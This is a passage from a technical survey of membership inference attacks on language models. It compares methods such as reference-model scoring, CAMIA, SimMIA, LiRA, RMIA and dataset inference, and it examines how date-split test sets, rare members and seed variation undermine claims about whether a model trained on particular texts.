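An ideal reference model would have trained on the same kind of text as the target but on none of the same documents. But developers of large models all collect text from the public web, so their corpora overlap. If the reference model also trained on the text being tested, its loss on that text is lower too, and subtracting it removes the membership signal along with the effect of the text's predictability. If the reference model trained on a different mix of sources, the score partly measures the difference between the mixes.

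Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models. Their AUCs against the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on Wikipedia ranged from 0.510 for a small distilled version of GPT-2 to 0.579 for StableLM, a 3-billion-parameter model from Stability AI. On arXiv, the best reference model was a smaller Pythia, at 0.581. SILO, a model trained on openly licensed text, scored 0.453 on Hacker News, worse than guessing. Its training data included Hacker News, so it had probably trained on many of the members. Averaging the scores from all eight models did not help, perhaps because the models divide text into tokens differently.

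StableLM, the best reference model overall, is far from ideal because its training corpus also overlaps heavily with the Pile. Duan and colleagues suspect that it worked because its corpus was much larger, which let it match the target on non-members while the largest Pythia models still did better on some texts they had trained on. Against the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, which trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, StableLM did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.488 on Wikipedia and 0.499 on the web corpus C4. Outsiders cannot easily train a better reference model, because that takes money and access to the distribution of the target's pre-training data, as *Gap-K%* (2026) points out.

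### The same attacks on a date split and a random split

Published AUCs are often much higher than these. Yi and Li ran several of the attacks on WikiMIA, whose members and non-members come from different years. Wang and colleagues ran them on texts seen before and after a given point in a shuffled training run, which differ only by chance. Their comparison includes ReCaLL, an attack that measures how much a text's loss changes when known non-members precede it.

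| Attack | WikiMIA (64 words), Pythia-6.9B | Random split, Pythia-2.8B | Random split, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.600 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Zlib | 0.620 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Min-K% | 0.640 | 0.489 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.717 | 0.489 | 0.490 |
| ReCaLL | 0.898 | 0.498 | 0.521 |

All the scores in the two right-hand columns are within sampling error of random guessing. The attacks that score highest on WikiMIA drop the most. Model size cannot explain the drop, because OLMo 7B is about as large as the model in the WikiMIA column.

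The true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate were also low. The highest was 2.5%, from an attack called MoPe on the smallest Pythia model, and MoPe identified only 0.6% of members on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues did not test the reference-model attack, so Duan and colleagues' result of 0.558 still suggests that a small signal exists.

### CAMIA and the order of the losses

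In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging the token losses throws away useful information about their order. Their attack, CAMIA, fits a straight line to the losses along a text:

$$L_t\approx a\,t+b$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $a$ is the slope. Losses usually fall as the model gets more context, and Chang and colleagues expect them to fall faster for members. In one pair of web pages, the loss fell by 0.016 per token for the member and 0.001 for the non-member.

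CAMIA combines the slope with several other signals. One is the average loss over the first 200 tokens, because the context makes later tokens about equally predictable for members and non-members. Others are the number of tokens with a loss below a threshold, how irregular the losses are, and the loss divided by the share of distinct tokens in the text. Another is how far the loss drops when a copy of the text is placed in front of it. The drop should be larger for non-members, since the model has already trained on members.

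The attacker needs token losses and a set of known non-members to judge how unusual each signal is. An attacker who also has known members can train a logistic regression to weight the signals. The targets were pre-trained Pythia and GPT-Neo models, but the main results use MIMIR's strictly filtered texts, so the split between members and non-members is not random.

### Attacks that see only generated text

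Many commercial interfaces return text without probabilities. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) proposed a substitute for them. The attacker gives the model the start of a text, samples several continuations, and measures what share of the true continuation's n-grams they contain. High overlap counts as evidence that the text was in the training data.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* develops this idea, using as its main measure the share of tokens in the true continuation that fall within runs of at least a set length that also appear in the model's output. The attacker can sample several outputs and keep the best match, on the theory that a model rarely comes close to reproducing text it wasn't trained on. Against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, this attack had an AUC of 0.64 on WikiMIA, compared with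 0.55 for an earlier text-only attack that asks the model to pick the original out of several paraphrases.

None of these test sets comes from a random split. WikiMIA-2024 Hard uses old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, which removes most differences in topic but not in date. The paper also tests models fine-tuned on a known mix of instruction datasets, with non-members taken from datasets the developers left out. It finds that the attack works less well on newer models such as GPT-4o, but without random splits this is weak evidence that their privacy has improved.

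Yi and Li's SimMIA gives the model the true preceding words and samples only the next word, up to 100 times at each position, because a long sampled continuation drifts away from the true text. It scores each sampled word by how similar its meaning is to the true word's, so near misses get partial credit. It then repeats the procedure with known non-members in front of the text and takes the ratio of the two results at each word. A 128-word text requires 25,400 samples.

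The ratio is essential to SimMIA's results on WikiMIA. Without it, the AUC for Pythia-6.9B on 64-word excerpts falls from 0.754 to 0.537. The choice of non-members also matters. On 32-word excerpts, the AUC is 0.777 with the non-members most similar to the text under test and 0.583 with the least similar. As on WikiMIA-25, the ratio may reflect dates rather than membership. ReCaLL, which uses the same technique, fell to chance level on the random splits.

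Yi and Li also tested SimMIA on MIMIR's strictly filtered texts, so its results can be compared with CAMIA's. The table gives AUCs for Pythia-6.9B. The blind column shows Chang and colleagues' word-count classifier, which trained on 30% of the labelled texts and did not query the model.

| Source | Blind | Loss | CAMIA | SimMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
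| GitHub | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| arXiv | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| PubMed Central | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Web pages | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hacker News | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

CAMIA scores high only on sources where word counts alone work well. On web pages and Hacker News, where the blind classifier is close to chance, CAMIA is at best slightly better than the plain loss. The slope and its other signals may respond to the same style differences that the filter created, and a logistic regression trained on labelled examples can learn those differences.

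The evidence for CAMIA is stronger at strict thresholds. On Hacker News, the version that uses only known non-members caught 6.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.9% for the loss attack. On web pages, it caught 10.0%, compared with 6.6% for the loss attack, but the ordinary reference-model attack caught 9.8% and had an AUC of 0.64, higher than CAMIA's. Testing whether the improvement comes from membership would require running CAMIA on a random split, such as Wang and colleagues'.

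SimMIA does nearly as well as the loss on several sources without using any probabilities, so sampling can recover much of what the loss measures. But on GitHub and arXiv it beats the blind classifier by at most two percentage points, and on PubMed Central it does worse than the classifier.

### Gradient norms and a claim of over 90% accuracy

*Optimization and Robustness-Informed Membership Inference Attacks for LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper by Song, Zhang and colleagues, makes the strongest recent claim of success against pre-trained models. Their attack, OR-MIA, needs the model's weights. It measures the norm (length) of the gradient of the loss on a text, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the input and measures the norm each time, for ten values in all. A classifier trained on known members and non-members uses these values to predict whether the text was in the training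 data. Song and colleagues expect members to have smaller norms that change less under noise.

Reported accuracy was between 0.874 and 0.979 on arXiv papers, Hacker News and the Pile, for attacks on Pythia and LLaMA models of up to 6 billion parameters. Without the noise, it was between 0.642 and 0.812.

The mathematical argument that training texts have small gradient norms is incomplete. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient averaged over the whole corpus is zero, but the gradients of individual texts need not be, because they can cancel each other out. A model trained for one pass over its corpus also may not have reached a minimum.

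The test sets are a larger concern. Song and colleagues used 30 texts per class in each run, and describe neither a random split nor a blind baseline. Some other difference between the members and non-members could produce an accuracy of 0.95, though small samples alone would not. Their results for MoPe, a comparison attack that adds noise to the weights and checks how far the loss rises, suggest that there was such a difference. MoPe's accuracy was between 0.713 and 0.739 in their tests on the Pile with the three Pythia models, but its AUC on Wang and colleagues' random split was between 0.487 and 0.495 for models of the same sizes. Although accuracy and AUC are different measures, an attack with no signal should be close to 0.5 on both. Until someone repeats OR-MIA on a random split, its 90% is not good evidence that gradients reveal membership in pre-training data.

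### A detector trained on fine-tuned models

An attacker can train a detector on examples with known membership instead of designing a score by hand. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) obtained these examples by fine-tuning, which means training a pre-trained model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned ten models on three text collections, so they knew which texts each model had trained on. Their detector, LT-MIA, is a small neural network that takes 154 numbers per token as input. These include the fine-tuned model's loss, its loss before fine-tuning, and how each of the two versions ranks the other's most likely tokens. The attacker needs the full next-token outputs of both versions but does not have to train anything new for each target.

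On seven models not used in its training, LT-MIA had an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.760 for the difference between the two losses and 0.622 for the loss alone. It identified 37.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 17.1% at 0.1%. It also worked on three models with quite different architectures, with AUCs from 0.936 to 0.972. Training on more varied examples improved the results. With the total held at 18,000 examples, a detector trained on 30 combinations of model and dataset had an AUC of 0.860 on new combinations, compared with 0.796 for one trained on a single combination.

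The experimenters chose which texts were members, so no training cutoff date separates members from non-members. But the members are fine-tuning texts, and these results do not carry over to pre-training data. LT-MIA has an almost perfect reference model, since the copy from before fine-tuning shares the target's design, vocabulary and entire earlier training. The features that compare the two copies also mattered most. Scrambling them lowered the AUC by 0.390 on the held-out models, while scrambling the features of the fine-tuned model alone lowered it by 0.259. An equally close reference for a pre-training text would be a model from a second pre-training run that left the text out.

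## Attacks calibrated with specially trained reference models

A text's loss may be low because the text is easy to predict or because the model trained on it. To tell which, a tester with enough computing power can train reference models, some on data that includes the text and some on data that doesn't, and see which group the target model resembles in its loss on the text. LiRA, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), works this way.

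### How LiRA scores a text

1. Collect a pool of texts that includes every text under test.
2. Pick a random half of the pool and train a reference model on it, with the target's architecture and training settings. Repeat with a new random half for each model.
3. Compute a text's loss under every reference model, and separate the losses of the models that trained on it from the losses of those that did not.
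4. Fit a normal curve to each of the two groups.
5. Compute the text's loss under the target, and divide the height of the first curve at that loss by the height of the second.

As a formula, the score is

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(L(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(L(x))},\qquad p(\ell)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(\ell-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses in each group. A ratio above 1 favours membership. Because the halves are random, each text ends up in the training data of about half the models, so one set of reference models serves for every text in the pool.

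The target's loss on the invented sentence about the ferry to Orsund was 2.51. Suppose the reference models trained without the sentence have a mean loss of 2.60 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and those trained with it have a mean of 2.54, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The target's loss is 1.8 standard deviations below the first mean and 0.75 below the second. At 2.51, the first curve has a height of 1.58 and the second a height of 7.53, which is 4.8 times as high.

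Now suppose the target's loss on a nursery rhyme is 0.42, and the reference models average 0.41 when trained without the rhyme and 0.40 when trained with it, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ratio is 0.94. The rhyme has a far lower loss than the ferry sentence, but this is not evidence of membership, because models that never trained on this copy of the rhyme predict it just as well.

Even a ratio of 4.8 is only modest evidence of membership. If half of the candidate texts are members, the ferry sentence has an 83% probability of being one. If one candidate in a thousand is a member, the probability is under 0.5%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that, for models that generalize well, LiRA's precision drops substantially when members are rare and the thresholds come from the reference models. It concluded that the scores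 are better used to rank texts by risk.

### RMIA and InfoRMIA

LiRA has to estimate two means and two spreads for every text, which takes many models. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), needs fewer because it compares the text with other texts. It starts with the ratio between the probability that the target gives the text and the average probability under the reference models:

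$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{\text{average of }p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The attacker computes the same ratio for a set $Z$ of other texts from the same population. The score is the share of them that the text under test beats by at least a factor $\gamma$, which is 1 or more:

$$S_{\text{RMIA}}(x)=\frac{\text{number of }z\text{ in }Z\text{ with }r(x)/r(z)\ge\gamma}{|Z|}$$

If 930 of 1,000 comparison texts have a ratio no higher than the tested text's, and $\gamma$ is 1, the score is 0.93. Each comparison tests whether the target model is more likely to have come from training on $x$ than from training on $z$.

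A share of 1,000 texts can only move in steps of 0.001, so many texts tie at the top, where an attacker who wants few false positives has to set the threshold. InfoRMIA, the successor that Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, describe, replaces the count with a continuous quantity:

$$S_{\text{InfoRMIA}}(x)=\log r(x)-\sum_{z\in Z}w_z\log r(z)$$

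The weights $w_z$ add up to 1 and are proportional to the average reference probability of each comparison text. For a single target model, the weighted sum over comparison texts is the same for every tested text, so only $r(x)$ affects the ranking. InfoRMIA then amounts to the ordinary reference-model score with specially trained reference models.

Tao and Shokri compared the attacks on GPT-2 models that they had fine-tuned for one epoch on short news articles, with four reference models each.

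| Attack | AUC | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| RMIA, 100 comparison texts | 0.857 | 0% |
| RMIA, 1,000 comparison texts | 0.877 | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 0.864 | 1.8% |
| InfoRMIA | 0.878 | 12.0% |

The AUCs are close, and almost all of the improvement is at the strict threshold, as expected from removing ties. LiRA ran here in a one-sided form, which uses only models trained without the text and measures how unusual the target's loss would be among them. Four models are also too few for LiRA.

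### LiRA on models trained for one epoch

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on pre-trained language models at a larger scale than anyone had before. They pre-trained over 4,000 models with GPT-2's architecture and 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of texts from the web corpus C4. The largest pool held about 100 million texts. In the standard setting, each model trained for one pass on 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal amount. The attack used 128 reference models, so about 64 had trained on any given text and about 64 had not.

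This design is the membership game itself, so any AUC above 0.5 has to come from the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.9 billion | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 0.654 |
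| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 0.553 |

All the AUCs are above chance but below 0.7. If training on a text always lowered its loss by the same number of standard deviations, an AUC of 0.70 would correspond to a shift of about 0.74 standard deviations, and the attack would catch about 6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. In reality the shift differs between texts, and a few large shifts could raise the share of members caught at the same false-positive rate without changing the AUC much.

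The AUC does not rise or fall consistently with model size. Sampling error can't explain the drop at 489 million parameters, because the attack scored tens of millions of texts at that size. The true-positive rates rose up to 302 million parameters and then fell sharply. Hayes and colleagues had expected them to stay roughly level, because the training data grew along with the models.

They offer two tentative explanations. The first is that small differences between training runs can flip the decision on individual texts, which matters most at very low false-positive rates. The second is that 20 tokens per parameter is only one of several published rules for how long to train a model.

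Neither explanation accounts well for the AUCs. A few flipped texts would hardly change the ranking of millions, and a poor choice of training length should produce a gradual trend, not a fall of 0.14 from one size to the next. Training settings may matter more. In another experiment, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.573 after the first pass of a ten-epoch run, although it had trained on the same amount of text as the one in the table. Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap to variation between runs and substantially different learning rates. Since a change in training settings can move the AUC by 0.1 at a fixed size, the table is weak evidence that a 489-million-parameter model exposes its training data less than a 302-million-parameter one.

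Repeated web pages do not seem to explain the membership signal. When Hayes and colleagues removed texts that shared a long opening with another text, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model went from 0.683 to 0.680. But this removed only about 4% of C4, so a stricter filter might have had more effect.

### How many reference models are enough

More reference models would not have raised these AUCs above 0.7. On the 140-million-parameter model, going from one to eight reference models of each kind (trained with and without the text) gave a relative increase in AUC of 13.3%. Going from eight to 64 added another 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 added 0.2%.

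The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that weak attacks miss a real signal. Calculated from those percentages, LiRA's AUC with one model of each kind was about 0.56, close to the best that Duan and colleagues got from off-the-shelf references on the Pile. With 64 of each kind, it was 0.678. The target was the same in both cases, so the gain came from a better estimate of what its loss on each text should be. A near-chance score from a weak attack therefore does not show that one epoch of training left no trace. It is still unknown how much weak attacks miss on Pythia or OLMo, because Hayes and colleagues attacked only models they had trained themselves.

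Hayes and colleagues also tried RMIA on the 140-million-parameter model. With four reference models of each kind, it beat LiRA, with an AUC of 0.643 against 0.594, but with 64 of each it did worse, at 0.658 against 0.678. In an earlier version of *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), Tao and Shokri object that this implementation departs from RMIA's definition, and that even so the two attacks are within a standard deviation of each other when there are many reference models. Both teams recommend RMIA for testers who can train only a modest number of reference models, though Hayes and colleagues found LiRA slightly better with one or two.

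The ceiling of 0.7 applies to the conditions of the experiment. The largest model had about 1 billion parameters, and none in the standard setting trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 850. One would expect a single text to matter less in such long runs, but Hayes and colleagues' tests with other corpus sizes showed no simple trend. Batches were also small, at 128 texts or roughly 51,000 tokens, while Olmo 3 used at least 4 million tokens. LiRA reduces each text to its average loss, so an attack that used more of the model's output might do better. An AUC describes the average over many texts, but many of the decisions on single texts change when the developer retrains the target with another random seed.

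### Who could afford the attack

Nearly all of LiRA's computation goes into training the reference models. The attack on the largest model in the table used 128 of them, trained on a total of 2.6 trillion tokens. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training Llama 3 8B once takes about 45 times as much computation as training all 128. Attacking Llama 3 8B in the same way would require 128 such training runs.

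An outsider would also need the target's architecture, its training settings and text from the same distribution. The developer has all of these, but is unlikely to train a flagship model another 128 times to audit it. Attacking small versions trained on samples of the corpus is affordable, and Hayes and colleagues have shown that it can be done, but the uneven trend makes it risky to extrapolate from small models to a large one.

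Outsiders who use the full form of LiRA also have to train new reference models to test a new candidate text, because the text must be in the pool before the models train. The one-sided form avoids this because it uses only models trained without the text, which can be ready in advance. When Hayes and colleagues tested the one-sided forms of RMIA and LiRA on a 10-million-parameter model, RMIA did better.

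Tao and Shokri propose using a copy of Pythia-160M saved after its first update as the reference for pre-trained targets, which takes much less compute to train. Their attack applies InfoRMIA to each token, with the rest of the vocabulary as the comparison set, and averages the results over the text. On MIMIR's lightly filtered texts, its average AUC was between 0.520 and 0.530 against four Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 0.518 to 0.535 for the plain loss. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack caught 15% to 21% of members on GitHub, where the non-members are unusual files, but only 0.3% to 1.7% on the other six sources, about the same as guessing.

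Tao and Shokri chose such an early copy because it has trained on almost none of the members, and later copies worked less well. But after one update a model still gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, so its loss is about the same on easy and hard texts. Subtracting that loss changes every score by about the same amount. With this copy, the ordinary reference-model attack had almost the same AUC as the loss alone, 0.533 against 0.534 on the largest model.

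Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, looked for properties of a model's weights that predict how well LiRA would do against it. The best predictor of LiRA's AUC was stable rank, which is computed from the weights alone and measures how evenly a weight matrix spreads its effect over different directions. AUC tended to rise with stable rank, and the correlation was stronger than with the gap between training and test accuracy. However, Preen and Smith tested small image and tabular classifiers trained for 100 epochs, which are very different from a language model trained for one epoch. The method also gives a single number per model, so it cannot identify which texts are exposed.

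Preen and Smith survey other ways to reduce the computation these attacks need. A developer who trains the model only once can still estimate its leakage by using a randomly chosen part of the data as a control group, which suits an audit of the whole model. An outsider with enough non-member texts can train a separate model to predict, from a text itself, how low its loss would normally be, and then flag texts whose loss is below the prediction. The predictions are least reliable for unusual texts, because the separate model has few similar examples to learn from, and these texts are often the most at risk.

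## From a score to a claim about one text or a collection

Every attack described so far produces a score. To claim that a developer trained on a particular text, a tester still has to estimate how probable that is, given the score. The probability is seldom high enough to support an accusation about a single text, but weak scores from several hundred texts can add up to strong evidence if the tester has suitable texts to compare them with.

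### How probable membership is after a flag

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the candidate texts are members. This share is the prior, the probability that a text is a member before anyone tests it. With a true-positive rate TPR and a false-positive rate FPR, an attack correctly flags a share $\pi\,\text{TPR}$ of all candidates and wrongly flags a share $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$, so

$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

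The probability that a flagged text is a member depends on the share of candidates that are members, so a false-positive rate of 1% doesn't make a flagged text 99% certain to be a member. If 5,000 of 10,000 candidates are members, an attack that catches 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate flags 250 members and 50 non-members, and a flagged text has an 83% probability of being a member. If only 100 are members, the same attack flags 5 members and 99 non-members, and the probability is under 5%.

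The same rule is simpler when written with odds:

$$\text{odds after the flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

A flag from this attack multiplies the odds of membership by five. Raising a prior of 1% to a probability of 95% requires multiplying the odds by about 1,900, from 1:99 to 19:1. An attack that still caught 5% of members would need a false-positive rate of about one in 38,000 to do that, and measuring a rate that low would take far more than 38,000 non-members.

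The factor of five is an average over all flagged texts, and the factor for a text that barely passes the threshold is smaller. At an AUC of 0.70, if training shifted every score by the same amount, the average factor at a 1% false-positive rate would be 5.6, but the factor for a text exactly at the threshold would be 4.3. LiRA's ratio is meant to give each text its own factor, but its accuracy depends on how well the two fitted curves describe extreme losses.

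The prior has to come from outside the test. The probability that a web corpus contains a given article from a popular news site may well be above 50%, while a private email is very unlikely to be included. Server logs showing visits from the developer's crawler would raise the prior for a whole website. If people can't agree on a prior, a tester can report the factor and show what it implies for several plausible priors.

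### LiRA's precision when members are rare

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* calculates these probabilities from measured error rates. The experiments used classifiers of images and shopping records, not language models. For each training method, the researchers trained 256 models and attacked each one using a threshold set from the other 255, because an outsider who doesn't know the target's training data can't set a threshold on the target itself.

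The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, at an intended false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last three columns give the probability that a flagged photograph is a member, for three priors.

| How the classifier was trained | Members caught | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 10.2% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 2.8% | 22% | 73% | 95% |
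| With those measures, starting from a model pre-trained on other images | 0.56% | 5% | 37% | 84% |

In the last row, the true-positive rate is five times the actual false-positive rate, so the probabilities are close to those in the example above.

The classifiers in the first row were badly overfitted, and their loss on new photographs was 71 times their loss on the training photographs. In the other two rows, the ratio was 1.9 and 1.4. Across 41 configurations, LiRA caught more members where this ratio was higher. GPT-2's ratio was only about 1.1 even after about 12 epochs, so the other two rows are probably a better guide to language models than the first. Even so, a classifier trained for many epochs is very different from a language model.

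A stricter threshold helped less than the formula suggests, because thresholds taken from other models did not transfer well. At an intended false-positive rate of 0.001%, the classifiers in the second row had an average rate of 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points between targets, so a few targets must have had very high rates. With a prior of 1%, the average probability that a flagged photograph was in the training data was 67%, with a standard deviation of 35 points. When the researchers set the threshold on the target's own labelled data, there were no false positives, so every flag was correct whatever the prior. A published precision of 100% may therefore depend on information that an outsider would not have.

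### Decisions that change with the random seed

Even with a fixed false-positive rate, the decision on one text can depend on randomness in the target model's training. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter language model on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed, which sets the batch order. They attacked every copy using the same 128 reference models.

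The AUC hardly changed from copy to copy, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. The decisions on single texts changed much more. If LiRA flags a text in a share $\theta$ of the copies, two copies picked at random disagree about it with probability

$$2\theta(1-\theta)$$

This flip rate is zero when all copies agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. Hayes and colleagues count a decision as a coin flip if the votes are statistically compatible with an even split, which for 127 copies means between 52 and 75 flags. At a 2% false-positive rate, decisions were coin flips for 18.4% of members and about 0.03% of non-members. A looser criterion, a flip rate of at least 0.4, includes texts flagged in about 27% to 73% of the copies, and 39.8% of members met it. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, 15.4% of the correctly flagged members were coin flips, and 42.2% met the looser criterion.

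Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct flag on such a text is due to luck and doesn't show reliable inference about it. But the flag is still evidence that the model under attack trained on the text. If LiRA flags a text in half of the models that trained on it and in about 2% of the models that did not, a flag raises the odds of membership by a factor of 25. The instability matters mainly because LiRA will miss the same text half the time, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the model did not train on it. This reasoning assumes that the text has a typical false-positive rate, which the seed experiment could not check because each text was either a member for all 127 copies or for none.

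The training set was also about a thirtieth of the compute-optimal size for the model, which made the attack more successful overall than on the compute-optimal models. In a separate experiment closer to normal training, Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models with 140 million parameters on different random halves of 16.8 million texts. The estimated probability that LiRA recognizes a member averaged 0.543, and the standard deviation across models was 0.143 for a typical text. One standard deviation below the average, the probability is 0.40, so LiRA is more likely to be wrong than right. This variation comes partly from changes in the rest of the training data, so it does not isolate the seed's effect.

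The highest scores are only slightly more reliable than the average score. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores on a compute-optimal 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so being in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5. With a prior of 1%, the same factor would give a probability of 2.4%.

The re-examination of LiRA found similar instability in image classifiers. The researchers repeated the whole attack 12 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and compared the sets of photographs flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On average, two runs together flagged 2,142 photographs, of which 954 were flagged by both. All 12 runs together flagged 4,833, of which only 367 were flagged by every run. The rankings were more stable, with an average correlation of 0.835 between runs, and most photographs that dropped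 out of the top 1% stayed close to it. A developer who wants to find exposed training data should therefore examine a larger part of the ranking, or combine several runs, instead of relying on one short list.

### How weak scores add up

Averaging over many texts reduces the noise in the scores but leaves the effect of training in place. Suppose members and non-members have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and training shifts the average by $d$ standard deviations. Then

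$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(v)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $v$. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.18.

A tester now takes $n$ suspect texts and $n$ matched controls, which are comparable texts known to be non-members. If all the texts are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. Its expected z-score, the difference divided by its standard error, is

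$$z=d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

With 500 texts on each side and a $d$ of 0.18, the expected z-score is 2.8. Chance alone would produce a z-score that high about once in 400 tests.

| AUC on one text | Shift $d$ | Expected z, 100 texts per side | 500 per side | 5,000 per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.52 | 0.071 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.178 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
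| 0.60 | 0.358 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 17.9 |

The probability that a flagged collection was used in training still depends on the prior. Suppose the tester flags collections with a z-score above 2.8, and collections used in training have an expected z-score of 2.8. The test then catches half of the collections used in training, and its true-positive rate is about 200 times its false-positive rate. A flag would raise a prior of 1% to about 67%, whereas a single flag from a test with a ratio of five would leave it under 5%.

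These figures assume that every suspect text was in the corpus. If only a fifth of them were, the average shift is a fifth as large, and the expected z-score falls from 2.8 to 0.6. A tester would need 25 times as many texts to get back to 2.8. A positive result does not identify which texts the developer used.

Independence is a strong assumption, since articles from one newspaper share a house style, topics and formatting. If the scores of any two texts on the same side have a correlation of 0.01, and scores on opposite sides are uncorrelated, the variance of each average over 500 texts is about six times what it would be under independence. The z-score then drops from 2.8 to about 1.1.

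Averaging also leaves any distribution shift in place, so a larger sample can make a false conclusion look more certain. Even on arXiv papers from adjacent months, Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.534. If a membership score picked up all of that difference, 5,000 papers on each side would give a z-score of 6 even for a model that had trained on none of them.

### Dataset inference by text length and collection size

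Maini, Jia and colleagues introduced a test of this kind for language models in 2024, under the name dataset inference. They showed that combining scores across documents can reveal whether a model trained on a dataset, but they did not report AUCs. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, adapted the method so that they could measure its success on texts and collections of different sizes. It works as follows:

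1. Cut the suspect text or collection into chunks that fit in the model's context window, which is 2,048 tokens for Pythia.
2. Compute ten membership scores for each chunk, including the loss, the zlib score and Min-K% with several values of $k$.
3. Combine the ten scores into one number, using a linear formula fitted to 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members.
4. Compare the suspect chunks with chunks from known non-members. For a collection, divide the difference between the two averages by the spread of the numbers. For a single document, which has fewer chunks, compare their ranks.

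The members came from the Pile's training portion and the non-members from its held-out portions, so the two groups were not split by date. The table gives the AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the reported uncertainty for the collections.

| Unit tested | arXiv | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (43 tokens on average) | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph (one chunk) | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
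| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 ± 0.025 | 0.709 ± 0.340 | 0.844 ± 0.132 |

Membership inference performs at chance level on single sentences and barely above it on paragraphs. For arXiv, it also did little better than guessing on collections of a few dozen documents, and the AUC became high only at around 500 documents.

The formulas above predict this growth quite well. If each document counts as one independent paragraph, paragraph AUCs of 0.528, 0.511 and 0.523 should give AUCs of 0.94, 0.73 and 0.90 for collections of 500, and the measured values are 0.943, 0.709 and 0.844. The method therefore doesn't need a strong signal in any one text. But the formulas don't fit the result for the arXiv documents. Their AUC of 0.697 would make collections of 500 almost perfectly separable if the errors were independent. Either the errors are correlated or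 the collection test used less of each document's information.

The Hacker News AUC of 0.709 is too uncertain to show that the method works there, and it may be partly due to the small number of held-out documents. The Pile has only 4,800 non-member arXiv papers, for example, so Puerto and colleagues reused documents to build 1,000 overlapping collections. Two random pools of 4,800 documents typically differ in their average score by about 0.02 standard deviations. All the collections drawn from a pool share its difference, which alone can move the AUC for collections of 500 from 0.5 to about 0.62 or 0.38. The arXiv AUC is much too high for this to explain, but the Hacker News AUC is not.

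An outsider would also have trouble with the third and fourth steps. A newspaper testing a closed model may have no confirmed members to fit the formula to, and its unpublished drafts are not a random sample of its articles.

### The false-positive rate of a finished model

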